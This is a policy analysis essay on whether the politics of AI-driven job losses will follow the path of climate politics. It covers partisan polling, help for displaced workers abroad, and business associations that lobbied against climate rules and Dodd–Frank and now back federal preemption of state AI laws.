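Concern about AI was as evenly spread between the parties in 2025 as belief in global warming once was. In 1998, just under half of Republicans and of Democrats told pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, according to the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so but only about four in ten Republicans did. Dunlap and McCright attributed much of the split to voters taking cues from party leaders and the media they trusted.

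Senators from both parties still backed a bill to cap emissions in 2008, after their voters had begun to divide over climate change, but Republican support disappeared two years later. If AI followed the same course, members of Congress from both parties could keep cooperating for some time after their voters began to divide, but that period could be short.

The partisan gaps in opinion on AI in September 2026 were about two-thirds the size of the climate gap in 2008. But the parties' voters disagreed about whether climate change was real, and Republicans who doubted that the world was warming had no reason to support any remedy. Large majorities expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and both parties want the government to protect workers. Supporters of adaptation policy therefore start from a much better position than climate reformers did in 2009.

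Republicans and Democrats who both tell a pollster that workers should be protected may still disagree on how to do it. A Republican might want to restrict immigration or bring factories home, while a Democrat might want to tax AI companies. A similar division already exists in Congress, where members of both parties have sponsored bills to count layoffs and subsidise training, but only Democrats have sponsored bills to raise benefits.

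### Would job losses fall on one party's voters?

Leicht expects the parties to divide because AI will mostly displace Democratic voters. White-collar and junior jobs are more exposed to AI than manual and senior ones, so the people at risk tend to be young and live in cities, where Democrats do best. Democratic politicians would feel pressure to act. Republicans could dismiss the losses as other people's problem and point to the manual jobs that data centres create. They would also find it hard to campaign against AI while a Republican president was promoting it.

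An insurance fund for displaced workers would be harder to pass if most workers in safe jobs also vote Republican, because opposing it would be both in their interest and in line with their party.

Leicht was writing in 2025, and some of what has happened since supports him. Democrats have become more critical of AI, and all the bills to pay displaced workers are theirs. In the Axios-Harris poll, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their career or wages, but only by 40% to 32%. If the two parties had equal numbers of supporters, Republicans would make up 44% of the worried partisans, too many for a Republican politician to ignore safely.

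The difference between young and old is also smaller than Leicht's argument implies. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as did 72% of those aged 50 to 64. Only people over 65, most of whom have retired, were noticeably less likely to agree. Leicht himself says that anxiety about losing a job usually matters more in politics than actual job losses. This anxiety has spread well beyond young graduates in cities.

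His suggestion that Republicans could win support with data-centre jobs has held up worst, given how people voted on data centres in November's ballot measures. Construction work may still appeal to the people who get it, but it is hard to win over a town with those jobs if the town does not want the data centre.

His prediction may prove more accurate later. If AI keeps affecting mainly office work, and Republican voters see that their own jobs are safe, the eight-point gap could grow. A programme open to anyone who loses a job would make this less likely, because factory workers in Republican districts could claim from it too.

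### Help for displaced workers outside the United States

If American institutions were the main cause of delay, countries without a filibuster should do better. Several have created or widened help for displaced workers since 2021:

| | What it offers | Adopted | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU adjustment fund | Retraining and job-search help after layoffs of at least 200 people | December 2006; widened April 2021 | 2007 |
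| Sweden's study aid | Up to 80% of pay, below a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study | June 2022 | January 2023 |
| Germany's training allowance | 60–67% of lost take-home pay for employees whose firm is retraining much of its staff | July 2023 | April 2024 |
| Singapore's jobseeker support | Up to S$6,000 over six months for people who had earned S$5,000 a month or less | Announced August 2024 | April 2025 |

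None of these schemes requires workers to prove that AI took their job. The EU fund began much like Trade Adjustment Assistance, helping people who lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. In 2021, a year before Trade Adjustment Assistance closed, the EU opened the fund to workers hit by any large restructuring, including automation. But the fund is tiny. In 2024 the EU cut its maximum annual spending from €186 million to €30 million (in 2018 prices), or about seven cents for each EU resident.

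Sweden's study aid came out of a bargain in which unions accepted more freedom for employers to choose whom to dismiss, in return for better support for people who had to change careers. American unions struck a similar deal over tariffs in 1962, but Swedish unions are in a much stronger position to defend what they won, because about seven in ten Swedish workers belong to a union. Even so, the agency that pays the aid fell months behind at first, and many applicants had no answer when their courses began.

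Singapore shows that parliamentary speeches can be a misleading guide to policy. Its government has promoted AI more eagerly than almost any other, yet it introduced the country's first unemployment benefit. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so ministers who wanted the scheme faced few obstacles.

These cases suggest that American institutions explain part of the delay, but all four were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often other governments fail. Compensation is a marginal topic in nearly all of the 33 parliaments, so American institutions cannot explain why politicians say so little about it. Part of the reason must be that mass displacement has not happened. Another may be that many of these countries already pay decent benefits. A Danish worker with unemployment insurance can usually claim for up to two years, so Danish politicians have less need to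 propose anything new. Most American workers can claim for 26 weeks at most, so the same silence in Congress could do them much more harm.

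## Whether the same business associations are involved

Business associations sign letters, testify to Congress and bring lawsuits in their own names, so it is fairly easy to check whether the same ones are involved. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and Americans for Prosperity, the campaign group founded by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, all fought climate laws and parts of the Dodd–Frank Act. All three now want Congress to override state laws on AI. There is much less evidence that they oppose help for displaced workers.

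### The Global Climate Coalition

NAM set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the climate scientist James Hansen warned Congress about global warming. The Chamber was one of its founders. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructed the coalition's history from tax records, archives and interviews. It grew from 16 members to 79 in two years. On average, oil and gas organisations made up only about 15% of the membership, compared with about 22% for electric utilities and about 22% for the coal, steel and rail industries together.

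The coalition was cheap to run. Companies paid between $2,500 and $10,000 in dues in 1994, and the coalition's recorded spending totalled $8.3 million when it closed in 2001. Trade associations later spent far more. DeSmog's *New Study Reveals Billions of Dollars in Political Spending* (2022) reports that nearly 90 associations working on climate and energy spent $3.4 billion on political activities between 2008 and 2018, mostly on public relations. Associations with a history of opposing climate policy spent about $2 billion of the total.

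By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would damage the economy, and developing countries would have to make cuts too. The Intercept (2022) reports that the coalition aimed from the start to keep all measures voluntary. It got what it wanted at first. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits, and President Clinton's climate plan of 1993 relied on voluntary action.

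The argument about science then became harder to sustain. In December 1995 the coalition's own scientific advisers told it that the arguments against human-caused warming were wrong. According to DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, they wrote that the basic science "is well established and cannot be denied". That same month, the UN's climate science panel concluded that human activity was affecting the climate. The coalition joined a campaign accusing Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. The panel's chairman defended him, and governments endorsed the panel's report in July 1996. The oil company BP left the coalition that October.

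The coalition had more success with arguments about cost. A study it commissioned in 1989 estimated that cutting emissions by 20% would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Another, in 1998, put the cost of the Kyoto Protocol at $2,700 for a family of four. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of these studies, later said that he and his colleagues had deliberately not examined the full cost of doing nothing.

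In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The coalition had helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for the resolution. With other associations, it then set up a group that ran a $13 million advertising campaign on the theme "It's not global and it won't work". The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, required rich countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012 but set no limits for developing countries. Clinton signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in March 2001.

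Officials preparing to meet the coalition that June had written instructions to say that Bush "rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". This is weak evidence of influence, because officials often flatter their visitors. The 95–0 vote is also hard to credit to one lobby group. American unions had their own objections to the treaty, and a resolution with no opponents would probably have passed without the coalition's help. Brulle himself lists many other influences on climate policy in those years.

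### From disputing the harm to disputing the remedy

More than 100 researchers contributed to a survey of such campaigns edited by Roberts, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Obstruction*. In its chapter on oil and gas, Dembicki, Ekberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Role of the Oil and Gas Industry*, describe companies denying the science, frightening people about economic costs and trying to steer environmental debate in their own favour. Aronczyk, Boykoff and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Climate Discourse*, find that opponents have increasingly moved from denying climate change to attacking the proposed solutions. They identify four common arguments for delay:

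- Somebody else should act.
- Nothing can be done.
- Modest measures are enough.
- Any solution would do more harm than it is worth.

All four arguments could easily apply to job losses. An opponent of wage insurance could say that workers should retrain themselves, that nobody can slow AI down, that companies' own training schemes are enough, or that a tax would let China take the lead. But people also make these arguments in good faith, and they are sometimes right. GovAI, for example, has no obvious interest in obstructing the worker bills it has doubts about. The coalition's conduct was objectionable mainly because it kept telling the public the science was uncertain after its own advisers had told it otherwise.

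*Climate Obstruction*, a summary from the Climate Social Science Network, the research network behind the book, states that climate policy "has been sabotaged". That is a stronger conclusion than Meng and Rode's estimate supports, because they attributed less than a quarter of the Waxman–Markey bill's risk of failure to lobbying.

### Three organisations in three fields

All three organisations opposed Waxman–Markey. Change the Chamber, a group that campaigns against the Chamber's climate lobbying, says the Chamber led the effort against the bill. In 2009, NAM helped commission a study that predicted the bill would leave the country with up to 2.4 million fewer jobs in 2030. Americans for Prosperity has spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about two decades to stall climate action, according to Grist and VTDigger's *How a Koch-funded campaign is trying to reverse climate action in Vermont*.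 The Chamber has more recently lobbied to repeal federal rules on power plants, methane and transport, according to LobbyMap's *US Chamber of Commerce*.

On Dodd–Frank, court records are the clearest evidence. Besides the Chamber's successful lawsuit over company directors in 2011, three cases from 2012 involve organisations that also appear in the debate on AI:

- NAM, the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged a rule on minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa. An appeals court struck down part of it in 2014.
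- The Chamber and the Independent Petroleum Association of America were among the groups that challenged a rule requiring oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to foreign governments. A judge threw the rule out in 2013.
- The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and the 60 Plus Association, a conservative group for older people, joined a Texas bank in arguing that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was unconstitutional.

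The minerals and oil cases had little to do with banking. In them, the associations defended manufacturers and oil companies against provisions that Congress had added to a financial law. Banks and their own associations did most of the lobbying on the Volcker rule. Americans for Prosperity objected to the act on more ideological grounds, and in 2017 backed a House bill to dismantle much of it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) organised a letter to the Senate in June 2025 supporting a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. The Independent Petroleum Association of America signed it, along with many state and local chambers. The National Association of Manufacturers also called for a ten-year pause (*Tech Manufacturers, NAM Call for Consistent, Light-Touch AI Rules*), and its president welcomed Trump's order against state AI laws that December.

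The most telling document is Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a January letter to Congress that forty-two other groups also signed. The signatories include the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which ran television advertisements in 2006 defending carbon dioxide, and the 60 Plus Association. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, also signed, as did Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the super PAC network Leading the Future. Opponents of climate policy and a group with AI industry money therefore signed the same request. But the letter is about compliance costs, competition and national security, and does not mention displaced workers.

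The Chamber also uses cost estimates much as the Global Climate Coalition did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) warns that sweeping state AI laws could cost the economy over $50 billion and lead to a quarter of a million fewer jobs. Crenshaw, head of the Chamber's technology centre, describes an analysis of what comprehensive AI rules would cost if applied nationwide, with Colorado's AI Act as the example. Even if these estimates are right, the losses are less than 0.2% of the country's output and jobs, and Colorado replaced its act before it took effect. The Chamber is at least open about its interest, and there is no sign that it has hidden contrary findings as the coalition did.

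The table compares these organisations' positions on the three fields and on measures that would help displaced workers directly. Where an entry is blank, the organisation may still have taken a position that has attracted little attention.

| | Climate policy | Dodd–Frank | Federal override of state AI laws | Reporting of AI layoffs | Unemployment benefits | Taxes on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
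| US Chamber of Commerce | Opposed Waxman–Markey | Sued over several rules | Supports | | Backed the CARES Act in 2020; opposed the $300 supplement in 2021 | |
| National Association of Manufacturers | Founded the Global Climate Coalition; opposed Waxman–Markey | Sued over the minerals rule | Supports | | | |
| Americans for Prosperity | Opposed Waxman–Markey | Backed repeal of much of it | Supports | | | |
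| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Disputed the science | Sued over the consumer bureau | Supports | | | |
| Independent Petroleum Association of America | Opposed the methane fee | Sued over the payments rule | Supported the 2025 moratorium | | | |

The left half of the table is full, but the right half is almost empty. One explanation is that few of the worker bills have come close enough to a vote for anyone to bother opposing them.

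Employers have some reason to object to the rules on layoff reporting. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a law firm's summary of the June 2026 House draft, explains that employers would have to estimate what percentage of the lost jobs was due to AI, describe the AI they used, and say what they had done to retrain the workers. The draft would protect employers who made their estimates in good faith. The Washington Examiner reported industry opposition to the draft as a whole, not to this requirement in particular. The California Chamber of Commerce did oppose that state's layoff-notice bill, but it is separate from the US Chamber.

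The associations' positions on taxes are easier to predict. The Chamber, NAM and Americans for Prosperity all campaigned in 2025 to extend the 2017 tax cuts. The Chamber's *Employment Law* page highlights criticism of union-backed taxes on wealth and high incomes. These organisations are unlikely to support a new tax on AI companies, though they might put little effort into fighting one that spared most of their members.

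### How much the overlap proves

The Chamber would probably be active in almost any three policy fields, so its involvement in these three is not very informative. It takes a position on nearly every major bill that affects business and spent more than $65 million on federal lobbying in every year from 2019 to 2024. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI together would spend less than $13 million a year at their rate in the second quarter of 2026. The Independent Petroleum Association's involvement is more informative, because oil producers have no obvious reason to care how Colorado regulates hiring software.

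Lobbying disclosures cannot show who is paying for the Chamber's work on AI. They list the issues an association lobbied on and the total it spent, but not which members wanted the lobbying. DeSmog's *US Chamber of Commerce* notes that the Chamber does not publish its membership list. A chapter of *The Case for Climate Action*, by the Senate Democrats' Special Committee on the Climate Crisis, complains that oil companies used trade associations and campaign groups to hide their role in climate politics, and AI companies could do the same. Google and Microsoft have both disclosed that they belong to the Chamber, so it may now be lobbying on AI partly with technology companies' money and may not represent the same interests as when it fought Waxman–Markey.

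### Technology companies and climate policy

Large technology companies have often opposed the Chamber on climate policy. Apple resigned from it in October 2009 because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Several electric utilities, including PG&E, left at about the same time. In 2016, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft filed a brief defending President Obama's limits on emissions from power plants, while the Chamber and NAM were suing to overturn them. If the donors who fought climate policy also fight adaptation policy, the technology companies are unlikely to be among them.

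Their record is mixed, though. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes how companies with public climate goals remain linked to the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, which have lobbied against climate laws. Aronczyk and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest oil companies paid Google $23.7 million for advertising between 2020 and 2022. That was a tiny part of Google's revenue, so it is weak evidence about the company's political interests. Paying dues to an association that works against a policy the company supports seems more serious.

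The old opponents of climate policy do not always agree with one another either. The Chamber and the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, opposed the Inflation Reduction Act, but by 2024 they were prepared to defend some of its tax credits, according to The Daily Climate's *Major business groups plan to defend Biden's climate law despite past opposition*. Oil companies particularly wanted to keep the credits for hydrogen and carbon capture. Americans for Prosperity campaigned to repeal all of the act's energy subsidies. A business association can change sides when its members start to receive money, while a group with firm views about the size of government is less likely to. AI companies might therefore defend a subsidy that paid them to train people, but Americans for Prosperity would probably still object.

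AI companies also oppose some regulation without the associations' help. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026. The federal Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado agreed that day to pause enforcement. xAI sued in its own name, whereas associations sued on behalf of their members in the Dodd–Frank cases. This difference fits the same-position claim better than the same-actors claim.

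### Companies that predict the harm

Several AI executives have themselves warned of job losses from AI, whereas oil companies spent years disputing that their product was doing damage. Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is the best known. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. The next month, Sam Altman said that AI would eliminate some kinds of work altogether, such as customer support.

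These warnings make a campaign of denial harder to run, because a senator could quote them to any lobbyist who claimed that AI would not displace anyone. But they do not prove that the companies are public-spirited, since a prediction that AI will replace half of junior office staff also advertises AI to employers and may raise the value of a company that sells it. Oil companies had no comparable reason to exaggerate the effects of carbon dioxide.

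Others in the industry dispute the harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has publicly disagreed with Amodei's forecast. Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, published an essay in 2023 arguing that AI would not cause unemployment. Comparing either man with the Global Climate Coalition on this evidence would be unfair, because economists also disagree about how many jobs AI will displace, and neither man is known to have suppressed research that contradicted him. A closer parallel would be a company that found large job losses in its own data on how customers use AI, kept the results private and paid for studies that found none.

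Climate lobbyists have moved from denying the problem to attacking the solutions. AI companies could skip the denial. They could agree that many people will lose their jobs, but argue that a tax on AI is the wrong way to help them.

### Gas for data centres

AI companies and gas producers now share an interest that did not exist when Apple left the Chamber. Data centres need large amounts of electricity at all hours, and gas plants can supply it. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators approved three gas-fired plants, mainly to power a data centre for Meta. Chevron announced plans in January 2025 to work with the turbine maker GE Vernova and the investment firm Engine No. 1 to build gas plants for data centres.

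Engine No. 1's partnership with an oil company shows that new business can bring former opponents together. Engine No. 1 became famous in 2021 for winning three seats on ExxonMobil's board after criticising the company's strategy on climate change.

The partners have obvious reasons to lobby together on permits, pipelines, air-pollution rules and grid connections. Their interests overlap much less on labour policy. If a 3% tax on AI revenue led customers to use 3% less AI, a gas producer that supplies data centres might lose about 3% of those sales. But if a state refuses to let a data centre open, the producer loses everything it would have sold there. It has far more reason to spend money lobbying on permits than on an AI revenue tax, and hardly any reason to care how long unemployment benefits last.

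Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre operators is the most likely exception. It would fall on the facilities, so it could discourage companies from building them and directly affect gas producers, turbine makers and utilities. It is also the main new source of money he has proposed alongside his changes to unemployment benefits, so an energy lobby could weaken help for displaced workers by opposing the tax, without taking a position on the help itself.

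Unions may not resist together. Construction unions have supported data centres because their members build them, just as many supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline. These unions could be on the same side as the gas producers over Wyden's tax, while unions representing office workers want the benefits it might pay for.

### How far each claim holds up

The claim that the same actors are involved is right about federal preemption of state AI laws. Preemption is the AI industry's main legislative goal, and several of the organisations that opposed climate policy are now working for it. On adaptation policy, the claim is still mostly a prediction. The best direct evidence is the US Chamber of Commerce's opposition to the $300 weekly unemployment supplement in 2021, which was unrelated to AI.

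Colorado's AI Act is still the best evidence for the same-position claim, but it was not meant to help displaced workers. No bill to pay or retrain displaced workers has yet stalled after AI companies openly opposed it, so the claim does not pass the test for adaptation policy.

A mixture of the two claims seems more likely than either alone. AI companies can join associations that already have lobbyists, lawyers and local branches, so they do not need to build their own equivalent of the Global Climate Coalition. The Chamber could then oppose an AI tax on behalf of technology companies that once disagreed with it about the climate. If Congress takes up Wyden's data-centre tax in 2027, the signatories of letters opposing it will be better evidence of which associations are involved than anything available so far.
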